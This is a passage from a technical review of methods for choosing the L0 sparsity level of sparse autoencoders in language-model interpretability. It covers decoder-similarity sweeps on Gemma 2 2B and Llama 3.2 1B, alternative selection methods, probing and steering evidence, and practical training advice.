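Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs on the 50-feature data at a range of L0s, with five random seeds. On average, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0 of 11 and higher at L0s on either side. The theorem does not provide this evidence, which shows that training did not settle on the perpendicular but wrong solutions described above. However, the data suit the metric well, because the features are exactly perpendicular and the ground-truth SAE has a $c_{\text{dec}}$ of zero.

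When features overlap, the ground-truth SAE no longer scores zero, and the pattern of mixing is noisier. The curve's height then means little by itself, so only its shape is informative.

The target L0 also depends on width. It was 7.6 rather than 11 for the SAEs with 25 latents, so anyone who changes the width needs to run the search again.

JumpReLU SAEs gave the same result. Unexpectedly, when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the penalty coefficient, L0 stayed near the true value over a range of coefficients. A likely reason is that the synthetic features have a clear gap between "on" and "off". Dropping a latent for an active feature adds a lot of error, and switching on a superfluous latent removes almost none, so any penalty between these two amounts leads to the same L0. If this is right, a plateau in L0 would be a second clue to the correct value, but only in models whose features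 are rarely active at very low strengths.

### Changing L0 during training

Training a separate SAE for every L0 takes a lot of compute, so adjusting L0 within a single run would be useful. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested two schedules on the 50-feature data. Both changed L0 linearly to 11 over the first 25,000 training steps and kept it there for the last 5,000. The SAE that started at an L0 of 20 learned the correct features, but the one that started at 2 still had many wrong latents at the end.

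"Sparse but Wrong" suggests that a low L0 leads the SAE into a local minimum, a solution that no small change improves, and that a high L0 is less likely to do so. The asymmetry is clear, but 5,000 steps is only a sixth of the run, and longer training at an L0 of 11 might have repaired more of the damage. In practice, it is still better to start training with a high L0 and lower it.

Their automatic tuning method does this. Every 100 steps it changes L0 by a small amount $\delta$ and compares the new value of $c_{\text{dec}}$, averaged over ten steps to reduce noise, with the old one:

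$$s = \frac{c_{\text{dec}}^{\text{new}} - c_{\text{dec}}^{\text{old}}}{\delta}$$

The Adam optimizer then uses the slope $s$ to update L0. The search could stall above the correct L0, where the curve is nearly flat, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso replace $s$ with $s - 0.1|s|$ to keep L0 moving down. But Adam moves against the slope, so subtracting from $s$ pushes L0 up. The printed formula should be $s + 0.1|s|$, though the error may be only in the write-up.

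The method worked very well on synthetic data but needed a lot of tuning on language models, for three reasons. A change in L0 affects $c_{\text{dec}}$ only after many steps, so the search can overshoot or oscillate. Even a temporary drop below the correct L0 can do lasting damage. The slope near the correct L0 is also shallow, so noise easily hides it. The outcome depended heavily on the starting L0, the learning rate, the size of the correction and the limits on $\delta$. A user would therefore have to choose several settings instead of one, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that this limits the method's usefulness.

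### Other ways to choose L0

The stopgap from the early experiment on 20 synthetic features avoids the search by adding the losses at two values of L0, here 4 and 8:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{4} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{8}$$

The true L0 was about 5. With $\lambda = 1$ the latents still mixed features, but with $\lambda = 20$ the SAE recovered all 20. Many SAEs reconstruct the data equally well at an L0 of 8, and the low-L0 loss probably determines which of them training finds. At $\lambda = 20$ this loss has only 1/21 of the total weight, which is too little to cause much mixing itself. The result is encouraging, but the experimenter knew the true L0 and could choose values on either side of it. In a language model one would have to guess both values and $\lambda$, and could not check the result against the true features.

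Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed choosing the SAE that gives the shortest description of the activations. Imagine sending an activation to someone who already has the decoder. For each active latent, the sender must specify which of the $D$ latents it is, which takes $\log_2 D$ bits, and how strongly it fires, which takes $B$ bits. The description length is therefore at most about

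$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

For a public GPT-2 SAE with an L0 of 65, 25,000 latents and 7 bits per strength, this comes to 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 raw numbers at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. An SAE at the other extreme has one latent for every possible 128-token input and an L0 of 1. Ayonrinde and colleagues report 13,993 bits for it, but they seem to have multiplied the two terms in the bracket instead of adding them. The formula gives about 2,006 bits, which is still more than 1,405.

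To apply the idea, they fix a tolerance for the reconstruction error, train SAEs of various widths and L0s that meet it, round the activations as coarsely as the tolerance allows, and keep the SAE with the shortest description. On images of handwritten digits, the selected SAE had latents for pen strokes. Narrower SAEs with a higher L0 learned small fragments, and wider ones with a lower L0 learned something close to whole digits. Unlike $c_{\text{dec}}$, the method chooses width and L0 together. It requires training many SAEs, which Ayonrinde and colleagues list as a limitation.

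The bigger problem is the tolerance. At a fixed width the formula grows with L0, so the method picks the lowest L0 that meets the tolerance. An SAE that mixes correlated features can meet a loose tolerance with fewer active latents than the correct SAE, so the method can favour mixing, just as the sparsity–reconstruction plot does. It can also favour a separate latent for a combination of features. For example, if two features each fire on 40% of inputs and have a correlation of 0.4, encoding only which latents are on takes 1.94 bits with two separate latents and 2.01 with a third for the combination. At a correlation of 0.6, adding the third latent reduces the total from 1.94 bits to 1.80.

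Lee and colleagues try to do without a sweep. If features are perpendicular and have length one, the squared length of an activation equals the sum of the squared strengths:

$$\|x\|^2 = \sum_i m_i^2$$

Their SAE ranks the latents by their contribution to each input and keeps the number of top-ranked latents whose combined length is closest to the input's. An extra loss term, $(\|a\| - \|x\|)^2$, penalizes the difference between the two lengths during training. The number of active latents varies from input to input, and nobody has to set it.

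But an activation's length does not determine how many features are active. One feature with strength 10 and a hundred features with strength 1 give activations of the same length. The error bound that Lee and colleagues prove is also too loose to help. With 12,288 latents, it caps the sum of squared strengths only if every pair of directions has a cosine below about 0.00008. That is impossible in 768 dimensions, where at least one pair must have a cosine of 0.035 or more.

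On three layers of GPT-2 Small, the method gave L0s of 2,037, 2,067 and 2,104 at the recommended weight for the extra loss. These are more than twice the number of dimensions and are hard to reconcile with the idea that only a few concepts are active on each token. For a middle layer of the larger Gemma 2 2B, $c_{\text{dec}}$ suggests an L0 of only 200 to 250. The reconstruction was nearly perfect, but so was that of a BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 1,024. The method also still requires an indirect choice of L0, because L0 depends on the weight. In layer 6, raising the weight from 1/128 to 1/16 increased L0 from 315 to 2,344, and Lee and colleagues could not explain why 1/32 worked best.

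## Tests on language models and lessons for training practice

### The sweeps

The earlier reports of poor practical results at low L0 came from Kantamneni and colleagues' study of sparse probing and Bussmann and colleagues' paper on Matryoshka SAEs. Sparse probing trains a simple classifier on only $k$ of an SAE's latents to detect a labelled concept, such as whether a text is in French. If the SAE has a latent for the concept, a classifier with a small $k$ should do well.

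Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested whether the L0 with the best probing scores matches the one indicated by $c_{\text{dec}}$, the average similarity between decoder directions. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, using 500 million tokens for each SAE. For layer 5 of Gemma and layer 7 of Llama, they trained SAEs from three random seeds at every L0. For a comparison on layer 12 of Gemma, they used a billion tokens and added JumpReLU SAEs. They used more than 100 probing tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues and measured performance with F1, which combines precision (the share of detections that are right) with recall (the share of true cases detected).

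| Model and layer | Design | Shape of the $c_{\text{dec}}$ curve | Best probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 5 | BatchTopK | Elbow near 200, then a long flat stretch that contains the minimum | Near 200 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, layer 7 | BatchTopK | Clear minimum, elbow near 200 | Near 200 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | BatchTopK | Minimum near 200 | At the elbow |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | JumpReLU | Minimum near 250–300 | At the elbow |

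An earlier sweep of layer 12 used SAEs with L0 values from 10 to 250 in steps of 10, then in wider steps up to 2,500. Probing scores were best at an L0 of 200–250 for both $k = 1$ and $k = 16$. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also plotted results for layer 20 but gave no preferred L0.

On layer 5, picking the lowest $c_{\text{dec}}$ would give too high an L0. The elbow gives a better L0, but one has to find it by eye, and the probing results probably helped to establish that the elbow was the right point to use. The match on layer 5 is therefore weaker evidence than the match on Llama, where the curve has a clear minimum.

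On layer 12, $c_{\text{dec}}$ runs from roughly 0.025 to 0.04. Random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would average about 0.017, so even in the best SAEs, decoder directions overlap more than they would by chance. Some of this overlap presumably reflects real similarity between related concepts and some may be leftover mixing, but $c_{\text{dec}}$ cannot distinguish the two.

### Too high and too low at once

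BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs behave similarly at low L0. At high L0, $c_{\text{dec}}$ rises much less for JumpReLU SAEs, and their probing scores drop much less. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that this is because JumpReLU has a separate threshold for each latent, while BatchTopK uses one threshold for all latents.

Suppose one latent's feature fires at strengths of 3 or more, while another latent picks up interference of up to 4 from related features. A shared threshold of 3.5 turns off the first latent on some inputs where it should fire and turns on the second on some where it shouldn't. Lowering the threshold helps the first latent but hurts the second, and raising it does the opposite, so no value of L0 is right for both.

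Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that an L0 of 750 was too low for some latents and too high for others. They projected activations from layer 12 onto all the decoder directions and plotted the strengths of the projections. As with the Nth decoder projection, less mixing should bring most of them closer to zero. The projections formed a wide cluster at L0s of 10 and 2,000 and a much narrower one at 200. At 750 the cluster was narrower still, but there was also a large hump of projections above 10. In their interpretation, some latents had become cleaner while others had started to mix features.

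The hump is ambiguous, though, because part of it may come from latents that are active on the input and so should project strongly onto it. About 2.3% of the latents are active at an L0 of 750, compared with 0.6% at 200.

The thresholds in the JumpReLU SAEs are better evidence. They spread further apart as L0 rose, as expected if each latent was settling at its own cut-off. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports that a public JumpReLU SAE for the same layer has thresholds from 2.59 to 16.76, with a mean of 3.13. Most of its latents therefore need a low threshold, and a few need a much higher one. If that is typical, a single correct L0 is an approximation for any SAE with a shared threshold.

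### How much the probing peak proves

The evidence for mixing at low L0 is the jump in $c_{\text{dec}}$ in the sweeps, not the drop in probing scores. Probing would get worse even if, as researchers long assumed, lowering L0 only removed weak activations and left the decoder directions unchanged, because the latent for a concept would stay off whenever the concept was faintly present. But $c_{\text{dec}}$ would then stay flat. The probing scores do show that the SAE becomes less useful at about the point where $c_{\text{dec}}$ jumps.

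Probing uses only the SAE's encoder, while $c_{\text{dec}}$ uses only its decoder. In the May 2026 audit of SAE benchmarks, Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a public SAE among its latents, and its score on Kantamneni and colleagues' probing tasks stayed at 0.881. The encoder and decoder are trained together, so the two measurements are not fully separate, but their agreement on an L0 near 200 is stronger evidence than repeating either one would be.

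The differences in F1 are small. On layer 12 with $k = 16$, the scores range from roughly 0.78 to 0.84. Chanin measured the benchmark's noise by running it five times on one SAE, and calculated that two single scores must differ by 0.004 for $k = 1$ and 0.008 for $k = 5$ before the difference is reliable. These thresholds are for accuracy, not F1, but the 0.06 gap is far larger than either. The gap is also larger than it looks, because even an SAE with random weights and a matched L0 had an accuracy of 0.745.

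The exact position of the peak is much less certain. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE from three seeds each, and at $k = 16$ a different variant scored best for each seed. The variants differed in a training setting other than L0, but comparisons between L0 values probably have the same problem, so probing can rule out an L0 of 10 but can't show whether 180 is better than 230.

It is also unclear how well probing tracks correct features. Chanin tested this on 35 SAEs trained on synthetic data. At $k = 16$, the rank correlation between probing accuracy and how well decoder directions matched the true features was between 0.49 and 0.87, depending on the type of task. The correlation with how accurately the latents fired was only −0.22 to 0.51. The classifier is fitted with a separate cut-off for each latent, so a latent that fires too often lowers the SAE's probing score only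 slightly. Probing accuracy could therefore peak at an L0 somewhat above the one at which latents fire most accurately.

Comparing SAEs trained with different seeds would be a more direct test. Chanin cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that only about 30% of latents recur when the same SAE is retrained with a different seed. If a wrong L0 is part of the reason, that share should be highest near the elbow.

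### No sharp optimum in larger synthetic data

In the 50-feature data, an SAE at the true L0 recovered every feature. *SynthSAEBench* is much harder because it has hierarchies and four times as many features as latents. As L0 rises from 15 to 45, recall rises and precision falls, because latents that fire more readily detect more true cases but also produce more false positives. No L0 gives near-perfect detection, and the best F1 was about 0.88, from a Matryoshka SAE. Logistic regression trained on the true labels reached 0.974, so the activations contain information that the SAEs fail to extract.

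The best L0 depends on the metric. In Chanin's audit, the match between decoder directions and true features rose gently or levelled off as L0 increased. The F1 score of the latents fell steadily as L0 rose from 15 for four of the five SAE designs. For the fifth, Matryoshka SAEs, it peaked at an L0 of about 25–30.

The right target L0 here is lower than the true L0 of 34, because 4,096 latents can't represent every feature. The benchmark's firing rates follow a power law, and the 4,096 most common features account for between half and two-thirds of all activations. Ignoring the hierarchies, the target is very roughly 17 to 23. Neither measure has a clear peak in that range for BatchTopK or JumpReLU.

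This doesn't refute the 50-feature result, since an SAE with too few latents mixes features at any L0. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso themselves chose narrow SAEs for *SynthSAEBench* because they believe that SAEs for language models always have fewer latents than there are features. If they are right, the larger test is the better guide to practice, and it shows a trade-off rather than the single correct L0 found in the 50-feature test. They used an L0 of 25 in their follow-up experiments because it seemed to work well for most SAE designs.

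### Are most released SAEs too sparse?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso collected the L0 of every SAE that is on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring latents, and has an L0 reported in the SAELens software library. Most were below 100. Comparing these values with the 200–250 they found for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, they concluded that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0.

The survey is straightforward, but its conclusion applies a target L0 from one layer of one model to SAEs of many models, layers and widths. The other sweeps give this some support, since those on layer 5 of Gemma and layer 7 of Llama also suggest an L0 of about 200. However, both models are small, with about 2,000 dimensions, and all the SAEs in the sweeps have the same width. No sweep covers a model as small as GPT-2 Small or as large as those that companies deploy. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that cost limited them to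 a few layers and that they have no reason to expect other layers to behave differently.

The target L0 also depends on the SAE's width. In the 50-feature data, halving the number of latents lowered it by 31%. If the same proportion held in Gemma, an SAE with 16,384 latents would need an L0 of about 140 rather than 200. A widely used public SAE of that width for layer 12 has an L0 of about 125, so it may be close to right. The proportion depends on how quickly features become rare, which nobody knows for Gemma. SAEs with more than 32,768 latents would need a higher L0, so a low L0 would be further below the target.

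An L0 below 50 is very probably too low for a wide SAE on a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. One can reasonably guess that most released SAEs are too sparse, but the sweeps cover too few models to establish this.

Later work has not settled on 200 either. For the 2026 audit, Chanin trained new SAEs on the same layer of Gemma and at the same width, with L0s of 50 and 100, half the recommended value or less. The audit needed SAEs that differed clearly from one another, not the best possible ones, but the choice still suggests that 100 remains an ordinary setting. *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used six L0 levels from about 50 to 820. SAEs have also spread to uses where L0 gets less attention. *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (Zhong, Keith and Field, 2026) trains TopK SAEs on text embeddings to control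 for what a text is about when estimating cause and effect. It proposes a check for whether the SAE has too few latents, but no equivalent for $K$.

### Steering

Researchers also use SAEs to steer a model's output towards a concept by adding a latent's decoder direction to the activations. The results have often been disappointing. In the 2025 AxBench study, Wu and colleagues found that SAE steering did worse than prompting the model.

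Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that low L0 is part of the explanation. If a latent contains a 0.3 share of another feature, steering with strength 10 along the latent also steers with strength 3 along that feature. With many features mixed in, steering produces combinations that never occurred in the model's training, such as a token that is a dog, a cat and a fish at once. Negative components may not correspond to any concept.

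This is a conjecture, and they ran no steering experiment. If it is right, steering should improve as L0 rises from about 50 towards 200, with the model and SAE design held fixed. Wang and colleagues have 90 SAEs suitable for testing this, across three models, five designs and six levels of L0, but they studied whether SAEs with more interpretable latents also steer better. They had a language model grade the steered text from 0 to 2 on each of concept, instruction and fluency, and took the harmonic mean, so a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero.

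Interpretability and steering were only weakly related, with a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.30. Ignoring ties, this means that the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs. The relation was strongest at an L0 of 50, where $\tau$ was 0.54, and absent or slightly negative at 520 and 820. This pattern could support the conjecture if SAEs at low L0 differ in how badly they mix features and the worst do poorly on both scores, but each level has only 15 SAEs, spread over three models, and the uncertainty is large. A correlation within one level of L0 also does not show whether steering is better at another.

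Another result in the study is evidence against low L0 as the main cause. Wang and colleagues selected latents by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its next token. With the same SAEs, this raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma 2 2B and from 0.171 to 0.399 on Qwen 2.5 3B. Much of the poor performance therefore came from steering with the wrong latents. Even the improved scores are far below 2, so mixing may also have contributed.

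### Choosing L0 in practice

Someone training an SAE should first fix its width, because the target L0 depends on it, and then train SAEs at several widely spaced L0 values, such as 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800. Chanin reports that training an SAE with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B for 1.5 billion tokens took about 12 hours on one H100 GPU. At that rate, a run of 500 million tokens would take about four hours, and all six runs would take about a day. If L0 changes during a run, it should start high and decrease, although the evidence for this comes from synthetic data.

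The next step is to plot $c_{\text{dec}}$ against L0 and discard the L0 values on the steep part of the curve. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider $c_{\text{dec}}$ more reliable for ruling out a low L0 than for finding the best one, and recommend it as one signal among several. The natural candidate is the lower end of the flat part of the curve. If that point is hard to locate, a JumpReLU SAE is the safer design because it degrades less when L0 is too high.

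The choice between the remaining candidates should then depend on how well they perform on a downstream task, ideally with several training seeds for each. Chanin found the probing tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues the most reliable of the benchmarks in the audit, and they take only 5 to 15 minutes per SAE once the model's activations are stored. Two other popular benchmarks, Targeted Probe Perturbation and Spurious Correlation Removal, are poor guides because an SAE's scores on both can fall the longer it trains. On the second, a perfect SAE also ranked below 11 of 35 trained ones. Anyone who wants to steer a model should test steering directly, since interpretability scores predict it only weakly.

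Models of biology or chemistry may have no labelled concepts to test against. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think the case for $c_{\text{dec}}$ is strongest with these models, because it may be the only practical way to notice that L0 is too low.
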